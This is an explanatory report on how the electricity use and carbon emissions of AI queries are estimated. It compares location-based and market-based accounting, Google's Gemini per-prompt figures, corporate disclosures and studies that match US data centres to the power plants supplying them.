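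EcoLogits can report a minimum and a maximum as well as a single estimate. According to OpenGateLLM, the range accounts for variation in model efficiency. Both ends use the same zone, so a narrow range is not evidence that the zone is correct.

### The factors in How Hungry Is AI

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy, water and carbon footprints of 30 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. They worked mainly from the speed of each service. Public tests record how long a service takes to begin its answer and how many tokens per second it then produces. Leaving out some detail about how chips and other components share the load, they calculate energy as:

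energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + time to first token) × share of server power × PUE

For a large model, Jegham and colleagues assume that a server with eight AI chips and a rated power of 10.2 kW handles eight requests at once and runs at roughly half that power. Each request therefore accounts for about 0.64 kW. A 300-token answer that starts after half a second and is produced at 100 tokens per second takes 3.5 seconds and uses 0.62 Wh of computing energy. Applying the study's factors for Microsoft's Azure cloud (a PUE of 1.12 and a carbon intensity of 352.8 g/kWh) brings the total to 0.70 Wh and the emissions to 0.25 g.

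The study assigns these factors according to who hosts the model. OpenAI's models get values that Azure reports. Models on Amazon Web Services (AWS) get AWS's own PUE but the US average carbon intensity, because AWS discloses too little. DeepSeek's models on its own servers get national averages for Chinese data centres. Multiplying carbon intensity by PUE gives the emissions for each kWh of computing energy:

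| Host | Models | Carbon intensity | PUE | Emissions per kWh of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | OpenAI | 352.8 g/kWh | 1.12 | 395 g |
| AWS | Anthropic, Meta | 385 g/kWh | 1.14 | 439 g |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 600 g/kWh | 1.27 | 762 g |

By these factors, computing on AWS emits 11% more than the same computing on Azure, but the gap is probably too small to be meaningful. The 385 g/kWh for AWS is the same US average that Meta's *LLaMA* paper used in 2023. With the 2024 average of 341 g/kWh, AWS would be at 389 g, slightly below Azure. The order of the two clouds therefore depends on which year's US average is used, and the calculation includes nothing specific to the sites where Anthropic's models run.

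The gap between China and the United States is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (their parameters), so other companies can run them. If the same model ran with the same computing energy on AWS instead of DeepSeek's own servers, emissions would fall by 42%. On Azure, they would fall by 48%.

### Why the estimate for DeepSeek falls by 85%

Jegham and colleagues actually report a much larger difference between hosts. They estimate that a long request to DeepSeek-R1, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, emits about 17 g on DeepSeek's servers and 2.5 g on Azure. Total energy falls from 29.1 to 7.4 Wh. Dividing by PUE leaves 22.9 and 6.6 Wh of computing energy, so the gap breaks down as:

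3.5 (computing energy) × 1.13 (PUE) × 1.70 (carbon intensity) ≈ 6.7

On a logarithmic scale, computing energy accounts for about 65% of the gap, carbon intensity for 28% and PUE for 7%. From the two carbon figures alone, a reader might attribute the whole gap to China's use of coal.

The energy part of the gap is doubtful. Jegham and colleagues assume that the chips draw the same power at both hosts and handle eight requests at a time, so all the extra computing energy in their estimate comes from DeepSeek's slower service. But a service can be slow because many requests share each server, which may lower the energy per request. The energy gap between the hosts is fairly constant, at about 17 Wh for short requests, 20 Wh for medium ones and 22 Wh for long ones, though the long answers have five times as many tokens as the short ones. A long wait before each answer would produce this pattern.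 The model may be reasoning for some of that wait, but any time spent in a queue uses very little electricity.

Jegham and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's high figures reflect inefficient data centres, including a higher PUE. But that PUE is an average for China that they chose as an input, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's own data centres are inefficient.

### What a match with published figures can confirm

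How Hungry Is AI estimates that all GPT-4o use in 2025 would take 391,509 to 463,269 MWh of electricity and cause 138,125 to 163,441 tonnes of emissions. The emissions range includes some uncertainty about energy but, like the EcoLogits range, none about location. The calculation multiplies both energy figures by 352.8 g/kWh, so the upper emissions figure is 18% above the lower one, the same gap as for electricity. If the servers' true average had been 200 g/kWh, emissions would have been 78,000 to 93,000 tonnes, entirely below the published range.

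Jegham and colleagues compared their results with two company figures. One was the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT query. They estimate 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o request. This comparison covers only energy use, so it can't test a carbon factor.

The other comparison is with the French company Mistral, which published an emissions figure of 1.14 g for a 400-token answer from its Mistral Large 2 model. The estimate by Jegham and colleagues, scaled to the same length, is 1.09 g. This close match can't confirm the carbon factor, because an energy estimate double the true value and a carbon factor half the true value would still give the right total. The boundaries also differ, since Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment while Jegham and colleagues exclude hardware manufacturing. Checking the factor would require knowing how much electricity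 Mistral used per answer and which grid supplied it.

### Four places that get confused

A student in Brazil might use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, through an American company's cloud, on a server in Sweden. Location-based accounting uses Sweden's carbon factor for this request. Brazil, China and the United States are easier to identify, so people are tempted to use their carbon factors instead.

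The developer's country is irrelevant to the choice of carbon intensity factor once another company runs the model. *How Hungry is AI?* uses 600 g/kWh for DeepSeek's own service and the Azure factor for DeepSeek's models on Azure. An analyst who applied 600 g/kWh to every request for a DeepSeek model would therefore use the wrong factor for requests that Azure handles.

The cloud company's home country is also a poor guide to where a model runs, since the large American clouds have data centres in many countries. The US average may still be a reasonable guess for a request from a US customer, because so much of the companies' capacity is there, but it is less reasonable for a customer in France or India. Under market-based accounting, the cloud company's clean-power contracts affect the estimate, but the location of its head office does not.

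The user's country affects a request's emissions only indirectly. Providers may send requests to a nearby data centre to reduce delay, but they also consider spare capacity. A tracker at Haverford College uses the carbon factor for "the location of a single request", drawn from data for US states, Canadian provinces and about 200 countries and territories. The phrase could mean the user's location or the server's. If it means the user's, then with CodeCarbon's provincial factors, a user in Alberta would appear to cause almost ten times the emissions of a user in Ontario, even if the same server in Virginia answered both.

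### Clues to the server's location

If a developer has a partnership with a cloud company, that company's data centres are the obvious candidates for where its models run. Jegham and colleagues used this reasoning to link OpenAI's models to Azure. But a partnership doesn't show which site handles a request, and a developer can also use other clouds or its own servers. The same model may also run on different hardware in different places. Jegham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was on average 47% faster through Azure than through OpenAI's own service, and inferred that OpenAI was still using older A100 chips while Azure had moved to H100s.

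A cloud company's list of the regions where customers can use a model, such as "europe-west1", narrows down where the model might run. Once the region is known, its carbon intensity is easy to find. According to Electricity Maps' *API Reference*, a program can request either life-cycle or direct carbon intensity for a named data-centre region, at intervals as short as five minutes.

The list doesn't show how much traffic each region handles. If a customer chooses one region and the cloud provider promises to process requests there, the location is known. Under global routing, the provider picks a region for each request, and the list only shows which regions are possible. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* names user location, network delay and capacity as factors in that choice, and concludes that it is exceedingly difficult to trace the grid mix behind a given query. A five-minute carbon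 factor is therefore of little use to people outside the company, who don't know which grid to look up.

A regional endpoint is a web address for one part of the world. A customer of Mistral, for example, can use one to keep requests within a broad area. This is stronger evidence of the server's location than a partnership because it concerns the customer's own requests. But the area can contain very different grids. The server behind a European Union endpoint might be in France, at 41 g/kWh by Garland and Heneghan's figures, or in Germany, at 334, about eight times as much. The address may also identify only the entry point, so the customer needs a written statement that the model itself runs in the area.

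Companies give some location information in data-residency terms, but they write these terms for privacy law. Some terms cover only data storage, so the provider can run the model elsewhere. Even providers that promise to process data in one country rarely name the site, and in the United States carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between grid subregions.

Response times can rule out some locations for a model's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request can't have come from more than 1,000 km away. But the first machine to reply is often a relay near the user that passes the request on, and looking up the service's internet address usually finds the relay too. Timing the full answer doesn't solve this, because the answer takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, and most of that is computing time,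 which hides the delay from distance.

The simplest solution is for the provider to report the location with each response. Melious, a vendor that routes requests to a network of providers, returns the country where the model ran, the provider's identity and the provider's PUE. It estimates emissions using the carbon intensity of that country's grid at the time of the request. A national figure is coarse for a large country, but it removes the main unknown. A company that routes requests among several providers can therefore still disclose the location, as long as it records where each request ran.

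Even when a data centre's location is confirmed, the grid's emission factor can be wrong for it if the site generates its own power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have on-site generation, nearly 75% of it fuelled by natural gas. Standard grid factors don't include this power, so the grid average would be much too low for a site that runs its own gas turbines in a region with a clean grid.

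### From a bill to an estimate

A company that wants to include AI services in its Scope 3 emissions often has only invoices to work from. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes three methods, or tiers, for companies with different amounts of data. It illustrates them with FinCo, an invented financial firm that spends $100,000 a year on a model for its staff and a customer chatbot.

The Spend Tier requires only the amount spent. It multiplies this by 0.134 kg per dollar, a US average for data processing and hosting, which gives 13.4 tonnes. The factor comes from economic tables that are often two to five years old, and it mixes AI with cheap services such as web hosting. The method has no separate term for carbon intensity, so a company's estimate would change if the provider raised its prices but not if the company moved all its requests to a cleaner grid.

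The Activity Tier uses tokens. FinCo's logs show 13.2 billion tokens of input and 4.4 billion of output. For a large cloud company, the framework's default values are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens, 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens and a PUE of 1.10:

input: 13.2 billion tokens × 0.32 Wh per 1,000 = 4,224 kWh

output: 4.4 billion tokens × 0.96 Wh per 1,000 = 4,224 kWh

total with PUE: 8,448 kWh × 1.10 ≈ 9,290 kWh

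At 341 g/kWh, this electricity emits 3.2 tonnes. The framework's defaults add 0.3 tonnes for hardware and 1.8 for a share of the model's training, for a total of about 5.2 tonnes. Only the 3.2 tonnes depend on where FinCo's requests run.

If FinCo didn't know what kind of provider it had, the framework would more than double the energy per token and raise the PUE to 1.56. Electricity use would triple to about 28,800 kWh and emissions to 9.8 tonnes, with the carbon factor still at 341 g/kWh. When the provider is unknown, the framework's assumption about energy is therefore cautious, but its assumption about the grid is only average. This is partly reasonable, since an obscure provider probably has less efficient servers but could be on any grid. However, because the carbon factor is an average, the result is not an upper limit.

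A company without token logs may still be able to improve on the Spend Tier if its provider charges by the token. FinCo pays $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At the framework's default energy values, a dollar spent on input tokens buys 0.128 kWh of computing, and a dollar spent on output tokens buys 0.064 kWh. A $100,000 bill therefore implies between 6,400 and 12,800 kWh, whatever the mix, and the figure calculated from FinCo's logs is 8,448 kWh. If the energy values are right, a company can narrow its estimate of electricity use to a twofold range with only an invoice and a price list. This doesn't work for subscriptions with a flat monthly fee per employee, because the bill is the same for heavy and light users.

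The Provider Tier uses the provider's own figures for emissions per token. According to the framework, Google is the only developer of leading models that publishes figures per request. Those figures cover its whole fleet, so a customer can't tie them to a region.

Customers who use a model through a cloud account can also get carbon reports covering their wider cloud use. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes location-based figures that use hourly emission factors, and separate market-based figures that account for the company's clean-power purchases. Amazon added location-based figures to its customer reports in 2025, according to AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool CCFT Release Notes*. According to the framework, Amazon and Microsoft don't list their main AI services separately in their published methods, and Google has no specific step for allocating emissions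 to AI. A customer may therefore know its cloud account's total emissions fairly well but have to estimate AI's share.

### A default, a weighted mix or a range

A company that has an electricity estimate but no location can choose a single default, average the likely regions or report a range. Suppose FinCo's provider uses global routing and lists data centres in the United States, Germany and France. FinCo guesses from announced capacity that they handle 60%, 25% and 15% of requests. With Garland and Heneghan's national averages of 384, 334 and 41 g/kWh, the weighted factor is:

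0.60 × 384 + 0.25 × 334 + 0.15 × 41 ≈ 320 g/kWh

For 9,290 kWh, the three approaches give:

| Approach | Carbon factor | Emissions from electricity |
|---|---|---|
| US average as the default | 384 g/kWh | 3.6 tonnes |
| Mix weighted by capacity | 320 g/kWh | 3.0 tonnes |
| Range across the three countries | 41–384 g/kWh | 0.4–3.6 tonnes |

A default is easy to check, and companies that use the same one can compare their electricity use fairly. But there is no agreed default. Prismatic Labs, which publishes a small open-source calculator, uses a world average of 436 g/kWh, 28% above the framework's 341. With a fixed default, a company also gets no credit for choosing a cleaner region, which is one of the few things a customer can do about carbon intensity.

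The weighted mix suits a provider that spreads requests across its sites. It is the best single guess for a large number of requests, even though no individual request runs on a 320 g/kWh grid. Its main weakness is that the weights are based on capacity, which may not match traffic, because some data centres mostly train models and others are half empty. If France handled 35% of FinCo's requests and the United States 40%, the factor would fall by about a fifth, to 251 g/kWh. If the provider sent all of FinCo's requests to a US site because FinCo is American, the US average would be a better estimate than the mix.

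The range best reflects the uncertainty about location, but its highest value here is almost ten times its lowest, which is too wide for a company to measure progress against a target. Adding up the lowest and highest values for several suppliers also exaggerates the uncertainty, because it is unlikely that every supplier is at the same extreme. The range also depends on which countries are included. If FinCo knew nothing about location, Garland and Heneghan's national averages, from 41 g/kWh in France to 671 in India, would give 0.4 to 6.2 tonnes.

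For FinCo, the weighted mix would be a sensible main figure, with the range next to it and the weights in a note. A company with no list of regions has little choice but to use a default. Either company should also publish the kilowatt-hours, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends, so that anyone who later learns the location can recalculate the emissions. The framework also advises customers to ask their providers for better data, starting with electricity per token and the serving region. In the framework's example, FinCo's region is "U.S. East". If FinCo knew this, it could drop France and Germany and use a factor for the eastern United States, though it would still need to know which of the several grids there supplies the data centre.

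## Google's emissions figure for a Gemini prompt

Google knows how much power its servers draw, how many prompts they answer and which grids supply them, all of which outside estimators have to guess. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this data in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* to calculate the footprint of a text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They found that the median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and caused 0.03 g of CO2-equivalent emissions.

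The carbon figure is low partly because the calculation credits Google for the clean power it buys. With the average emission factor of the grids that supply Google's data centres, the same prompt comes to about 0.09 g, nearly three times as much.

### What the 0.24 Wh includes

Elsworth and colleagues measured electricity use at the machines' power supplies. They identified every model involved in answering prompts, including small ones that only rank or classify. They added up the electricity each model's machines used over at least a day and divided by the number of prompts.

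Active AI chips account for 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh, and the processors and memory beside them for 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods add 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead add another 0.02. The researchers also repeated the calculation as a typical benchmark would, counting only the AI chips and only the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh. Google's headline figure is 2.4 times that, so the company did not choose the narrowest boundary for energy.

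The figure leaves out model training, data storage, the public internet and the user's own device. It also covers only text, so it doesn't apply to requests to generate images or videos.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median in an unusual way. They ranked the models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt, which was 0.24 Wh. They preferred this to an overall mean because a few very heavy prompts would pull the mean up. Their choice makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but calculating a total for Gemini would require the mean, which they didn't publish.

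### From 0.24 Wh to 0.03 g

The calculation multiplies the energy by a carbon factor and adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware, along with some of Google's direct emissions. The factor is 94 g/kWh, Google's market-based average for 2024:

electricity: 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh ≈ 0.023 g

hardware and direct emissions: 0.010 g

total: 0.033 g, which rounds to 0.03 g

Dividing Google's figure of 0.03 g per prompt by 0.24 Wh gives 125 g/kWh. This is not the carbon intensity of Google's electricity, because the 0.03 g includes emissions from making hardware. Rounding also lowers the result, which is just under 140 g/kWh with the more precise figure of 0.033 g.

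Elsworth and colleagues also give Google's location-based emissions factor for 2024, 345 g/kWh. They don't apply it to the prompt, but the calculation is simple. The third row below uses an older US average that someone outside Google might have used.

| Carbon factor | g/kWh | Electricity | With hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based | 94 | 0.023 g | 0.033 g | 31% |
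| Google, location-based | 345 | 0.083 g | 0.093 g | 11% |
| Older US average | 385 | 0.092 g | 0.102 g | 10% |

Someone who knew only that a prompt uses 0.24 Wh, and assumed the average carbon intensity of US electricity, would have come within 12% of Google's location-based figure for electricity emissions. In this case, the accounting method affects the estimate far more than not knowing where the servers are. It also changes hardware's apparent share of total emissions, which is almost a third under market-based accounting and about a tenth under location-based accounting.

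Google also announced that emissions per median prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. Most of this came from a 33-fold drop in energy use per prompt, mainly because the models became more efficient. The market-based emissions factor also fell, from 135 to 94 g/kWh, which brings the drop in electricity emissions to 47-fold. With the location-based factor, which fell only from 366 to 345 g/kWh, the drop would be about 35-fold. Emissions per prompt therefore fell substantially on either basis, though clean-power purchases make the drop look somewhat larger.

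### How purchases lower a market-based factor

A registry issues an energy certificate for each megawatt-hour that a registered plant generates, and the plant's owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. A buyer who retires the certificate, so that nobody else can use it, may count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption at that plant's emission rate, which is zero for wind or solar.

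The small grid described at the start produces 60 MWh of wind power and 40 MWh of gas power in an hour and emits 16 tonnes, an average of 160 g/kWh. Suppose a data centre uses 50 MWh and buys certificates for 50 MWh of the wind. Its location-based emissions are 8 tonnes and its market-based emissions are zero. The grid still emits 16 tonnes, so the other customers should report all of it. Their 50 MWh, which accountants call the residual mix, consists of 10 MWh of unclaimed wind and 40 MWh of gas and averages 320 g/kWh. If they keep using 160 g/kWh, they report only 8 tonnes, and half of the grid's emissions are missing from the market-based accounts.

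This can easily happen outside Europe. Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes its methods in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. It notes that comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe and that customers elsewhere may count the same clean power twice. Amazon uses a residual mix for the United States, but it subtracts only the sales certified by one scheme, Green-e.

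A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract to buy a power plant's output for many years. Buyers often sign one before the plant is built, and it usually includes the certificates. The plant doesn't have to be near the buyer. In a "virtual" PPA, the plant sells its electricity locally, and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and a price they agreed in advance.

In 2024, Google's purchases lowered its emissions factor by 251 g/kWh, from 345 on a location basis to 94 on a market basis. Alphabet's 2025 totals imply a wider gap. Dividing its Scope 2 emissions by its electricity use gives about 348 g/kWh on a location basis and 65 on a market basis. A 0.24 Wh prompt would therefore have market-based electricity emissions of 0.016 g, roughly a third less than in 2024, even though the grids were no cleaner.

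### The same prompt by region

Both of Google's factors are averages for a worldwide fleet. Ernst & Young's report breaks down Alphabet's electricity and emissions by region, which makes it possible to calculate regional factors and apply them to a 0.24 Wh prompt:

| Region, 2025 | Share of electricity | Location-based | Market-based | Prompt, location-based | Prompt, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
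| North America | 74% | 363 g/kWh | 24 g/kWh | 0.087 g | 0.006 g |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 14% | 175 g/kWh | 21 g/kWh | 0.042 g | 0.005 g |
| Latin America | 1% | 204 g/kWh | 22 g/kWh | 0.049 g | 0.005 g |
| Asia Pacific | 10% | 501 g/kWh | 420 g/kWh | 0.120 g | 0.101 g |

A prompt in Asia Pacific emits about 1.4 times as much as one in North America on a location basis, and 17 times as much on a market basis. Asia Pacific uses a tenth of Alphabet's electricity but accounts for two-thirds of its market-based emissions, because Alphabet has clean-power claims for only 15% of its consumption there, compared with 90% in North America. Multiplying the 3.8 million MWh in Asia Pacific not covered by these claims by the region's 501 g/kWh gives 1.9 million tonnes, almost exactly what Alphabet reports.

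Alphabet nevertheless says that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable sources in 2025. This claim follows looser rules than its emissions accounting. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a certificate has to come from the same market as the electricity it covers, and Alphabet can't yet buy much renewable power in some places where it operates. For the 100% claim, it makes up the shortfall with surplus purchases elsewhere. It also counts renewable power already in the local grid mix, which accounts for 24% of the total.

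Amazon similarly adds the renewable power in the grid to the output of its own projects before dividing by its consumption. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports 100% "direct renewable electricity", which also includes the renewable part of the grid mix, alongside 2.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions. A company's renewable percentage therefore can't stand in for its carbon factor. An analyst who assumed that 100% renewable meant 0 g/kWh would get the wrong factor for Google, even by Google's own market-based accounts.

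### Whether the purchases add clean power

The Kairos Fellowship, an advocacy group, told Computer Weekly that Google was using market-based accounting to obscure its real emissions when it announced a 12% fall in data-centre energy emissions. Google does publish location-based totals, but the criticism fits the Gemini figure fairly well, since a reader who wants a location-based estimate has to find the 345 g/kWh in the methods section and multiply it by the energy used per prompt.

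A more serious objection is that many certificates don't change how power plants run. A company gets the same credit for a certificate from a decades-old dam as for one from a wind farm that its own contract helped to finance. Buying the dam's certificate earns its owner a little extra and lowers the buyer's reported emissions, but the dam would have run anyway, so other plants burn as much gas as before.

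The best-known empirical study is *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, by Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022). They examined companies with climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement. Without the reductions claimed through certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2) did not fall fast enough between 2015 and 2019 to meet the 1.5 °C goal. They estimated that, if the trend continued, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not reduce real emissions. This figure reflects how heavily the companies rely on certificates, and it depends on the assumption, taken from earlier research, that certificates rarely lead to new renewable power plants.

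Microsoft's accounts are a more recent example. Between its 2020 and 2024 financial years, the company's electricity use nearly tripled while its market-based emissions fell from 456,119 to 259,090 tonnes. In February 2025 it stopped using "spot" certificates, which it defines as certificates bought separately from electricity, under agreements that deliver within two years. S&P Global (2026) describes these as purchases from existing renewable projects, a practice that critics have long called greenwashing. In the financial year to June 2025, Microsoft's market-based emissions rose to 2,707,428 tonnes, more than ten times the previous year's figure. Its location-based emissions rose by only 21%, slightly less than its electricity use. The market-based figure jumped mostly because Microsoft had stopped using cheap certificates, but someone who saw only that figure would have thought the company's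 power had suddenly become much dirtier.

Even so, Microsoft's market-based total remained 77% below its location-based one, and the rest of its purchases were mainly long-term contracts. Market-based accounting is much easier to defend for these contracts. A wind or solar developer has to borrow most of the cost before selling any electricity, and lenders want to see a reliable income, which a long contract with a rich technology company provides. If the plant wouldn't otherwise exist, the buyer can fairly claim credit for the emissions the plant avoids, but a location-based account credits the buyer only through a slightly cleaner grid average.

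Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Amazon had deals for over 712 projects with 42 GW of capacity by January 2026, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. These figures don't show how much of that capacity is additional, because some developers would have found another buyer. Google also warns that changes to projects and terminated contracts may affect how much electricity the projects eventually generate.

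Timing is a further problem, even when a plant clearly would not have been built without the buyer. Under the present rules, solar power generated in June can be counted against the electricity a data centre uses on a December night. Google has begun using certificates that record the hour of generation, though Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that few are available. Google and Microsoft disagree with Amazon and Meta over a proposal to make companies match their electricity use with generation in the same hour, according to Heatmap.

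Google buys mostly through long-term contracts, so the complaint about old dams applies less to it than to a company that relies on spot certificates. Its 0.023 g figure reasonably accounts for the electricity Google has paid for, but 0.083 g is a much better estimate of what power plants emitted to supply the prompt.

### What the large companies publish

The four largest technology companies that build AI data centres all publish both totals. The table gives the latest figures from Ernst & Young's report on Alphabet, its *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Amazon, Microsoft's fact sheet, and Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025). The last two columns divide emissions by electricity use. Meta's electricity use comes from its *Environmental Data Index* (2025), and Ernst & Young's report on Amazon gives no electricity total.

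| Company | Year | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Location-based (g/kWh) | Market-based (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 348 | 65 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 325 | 73 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | – | – |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.0014 | 324 | 0.07 |

The location-based footprint of a kilowatt-hour varies by only 7% across Google, Microsoft and Meta, but Microsoft's market-based factor is about a thousand times Meta's. If each company ran a 0.24 Wh prompt, all three could report about 0.08 g of location-based electricity emissions. Their market-based figures would be 0.016 g at Google, 0.018 g at Microsoft and 0.00002 g at Meta. A ranking of their chatbots by market-based emissions would mostly reflect differences in how the companies buy electricity.

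Meta has also published both figures for individual models. Its model card for Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024, lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes on a location basis and zero on a market basis. This is more useful than Google's presentation because readers can see both numbers together and choose the one that fits their question.

Company totals also include emissions from activities other than AI. Amazon's total covers warehouses and delivery vans that charge from the grid, and the company doesn't publish separate emissions for its cloud business. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that most or all of the industry's reports don't list AI separately.

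Accounting boundaries also vary. Google rents space in other companies' data centres, and in 2025 it counted the electricity for its own servers there under Scope 2 but the electricity for cooling and lighting under Scope 3. Emissions from that cooling and lighting were 555,000 tonnes, equal to a fifth of Google's market-based Scope 2 total.

Mistral worked with the French environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4 on its figure of 1.14 g for a 400-token answer. That is about 35 times Google's 0.033 g but only 12 times the location-based 0.093 g, so Google's purchases may account for nearly two-thirds of the larger ratio. The models, the answer lengths and the parts of the life cycle that each company counted also differ, so the remaining gap doesn't show that Gemini is 12 times cleaner.

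OpenAI has disclosed less than Google. Its chief executive said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh but, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, did not give the measurement boundary or method. He gave no carbon figure either. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions. Outsiders therefore have to make their own estimates. For example, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic could emit 32 million tonnes of CO2 in 2028.

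A California law, SB 253, was supposed to change this. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their worldwide Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. According to Marketplace, the law covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

But both companies rent much of their computing from others, including Microsoft and Amazon. Raimonde and Maxwell note that the companies could therefore class the emissions from this computing as Scope 3, which California didn't plan to require until 2027. The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court held that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the right to free speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), that part of the law is on hold for the foreseeable future. OpenAI or Anthropic could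 comply fully and still report little more than the emissions from energy used in its offices. Emissions from the electricity that runs ChatGPT and Claude would then appear mainly in the cloud companies' Scope 2 totals, combined with those from everything else they run.

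## Matching US data centres to the power plants that supply them

The big technology companies publish emissions for the whole company or for large regions, so nobody can look up the emissions of a single data centre. Academic researchers have tried to fill this gap by listing data centres, estimating how much electricity each one uses and working out which power plants supply it. A group led from Harvard has done this twice for the United States. In 2024 it found that data centres' electricity was 48% more carbon-intensive than the US average. But in November 2026, for a smaller set of very large sites, it found a carbon intensity about 10% below the average.

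### Finding 2,132 data centres

The United States has no public register of data centres. In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues started with a list of 2,144 from Baxtel, a company that tracks the industry. They kept the 2,132 in the contiguous United States and left out cryptocurrency mines.

Baxtel listed the power capacity, the most electricity a site can draw at once, for 1,795 sites. The researchers estimated it for the other 337 with a machine-learning model that relied mainly on floor area. They took floor areas from Baxtel, industry websites and OpenStreetMap, a free map on which they looked up the building at each address. The model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity between sites. Its estimates for single buildings therefore have large errors, but these sites are only 16% of the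 total.

The researchers then calculated each site's annual electricity use:

electricity = power capacity × 8,760 hours × 0.75

The 0.75 means that every site is assumed to use three-quarters of its capacity on average. The sites have a combined capacity of about 29 GW, so their estimated consumption is 192.6 TWh a year, or 4.6% of US electricity consumption.

Companies keep their utilisation rates private, so 0.75 is a guess, applied equally to half-empty rental sites and busy AI clusters. The total still looks about right. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, use 0.67 in their main analysis, which would lower the Harvard total to 172 TWh. They also cite an estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 by Shehabi and colleagues, which is based on server purchases instead of buildings. The electricity total could easily be 10%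 off, but an error of half seems very unlikely.

### From a building to its power plants

Nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular building, so researchers have to use a rule to match plants to data centres. Guidi and colleagues assigned each data centre to the grid region where it stands and assumed that every plant in the region supplies it in proportion to the plant's annual generation. A nuclear plant that generates 10% of a region's electricity is therefore assumed to supply 10% of the electricity for each data centre there.

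The emission rates came from the 2022 edition of eGRID, the EPA's plant inventory. Adding up the plants gives:

site's carbon factor = sum over plants of (plant's share of generation × plant's emission rate)

This sum is the region's average factor, so matching the data centres to 3,318 separate plants doesn't make a site's carbon figure any more precise than using the regional average would. The matching is useful for other purposes, such as identifying which towns are exposed to the plants' smoke.

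The rule makes several assumptions about supply:

- Plants outside the region supply nothing, so the calculation ignores imports.
- The mix is the same at noon and at midnight, and at both ends of the region.
- A company's contracts with wind or solar farms make no difference, as in location-based accounting.

The researchers also used only 3,318 of 11,973 reported plants, because the others lacked generation and emissions data. They expect the omission to have little effect, since the missing plants are mostly small.

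With these assumptions, data centres caused 105.6 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent between September 2023 and August 2024. Dividing by their electricity use of 192.6 TWh gives 548 g/kWh. Guidi and colleagues got the 48% figure by comparing this with a US average of 369 g/kWh from Our World in Data. They concluded that US data centres are in places with unusually carbon-intensive electricity.

### What a wider or narrower supply area does

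Most of the 48% depends on which area the researchers treated as the source of a site's electricity. The table applies regional factors and, in the last column, the US average of 369 g/kWh to the electricity figures in the 2024 preprint. Each regional factor is a state's emissions divided by its data centres' electricity use.

| State | Electricity | Regional factor | Emissions, regional | Emissions, US average |
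|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 52.2 TWh | 576 g/kWh | 30.1 million tonnes | 19.3 million tonnes |
| Texas | 18.9 TWh | 511 g/kWh | 9.6 million tonnes | 7.0 million tonnes |
| Oregon | 15.3 TWh | 585 g/kWh | 8.9 million tonnes | 5.6 million tonnes |
| California | 11.5 TWh | 379 g/kWh | 4.4 million tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes |
| Iowa | 7.5 TWh | 686 g/kWh | 5.2 million tonnes | 2.8 million tonnes |

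Using the US average carbon intensity for all 2,132 sites would lower estimated emissions from 105.6 to 71 million tonnes. Virginia accounts for nearly a third of the difference.

For Virginia, the preprint uses the factor for PJM, a grid operator that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. Illinois, Ohio and New Jersey get the same 576 g/kWh. Within PJM, the method assigns the same factor to a data centre near a nuclear plant as to one near a coal plant. The problem is starker in Iowa, where wind turbines generate more than half of the electricity but data centres get the 686 g/kWh of MISO, a grid region that stretches south to Louisiana. A factor for Iowa alone would be far lower.

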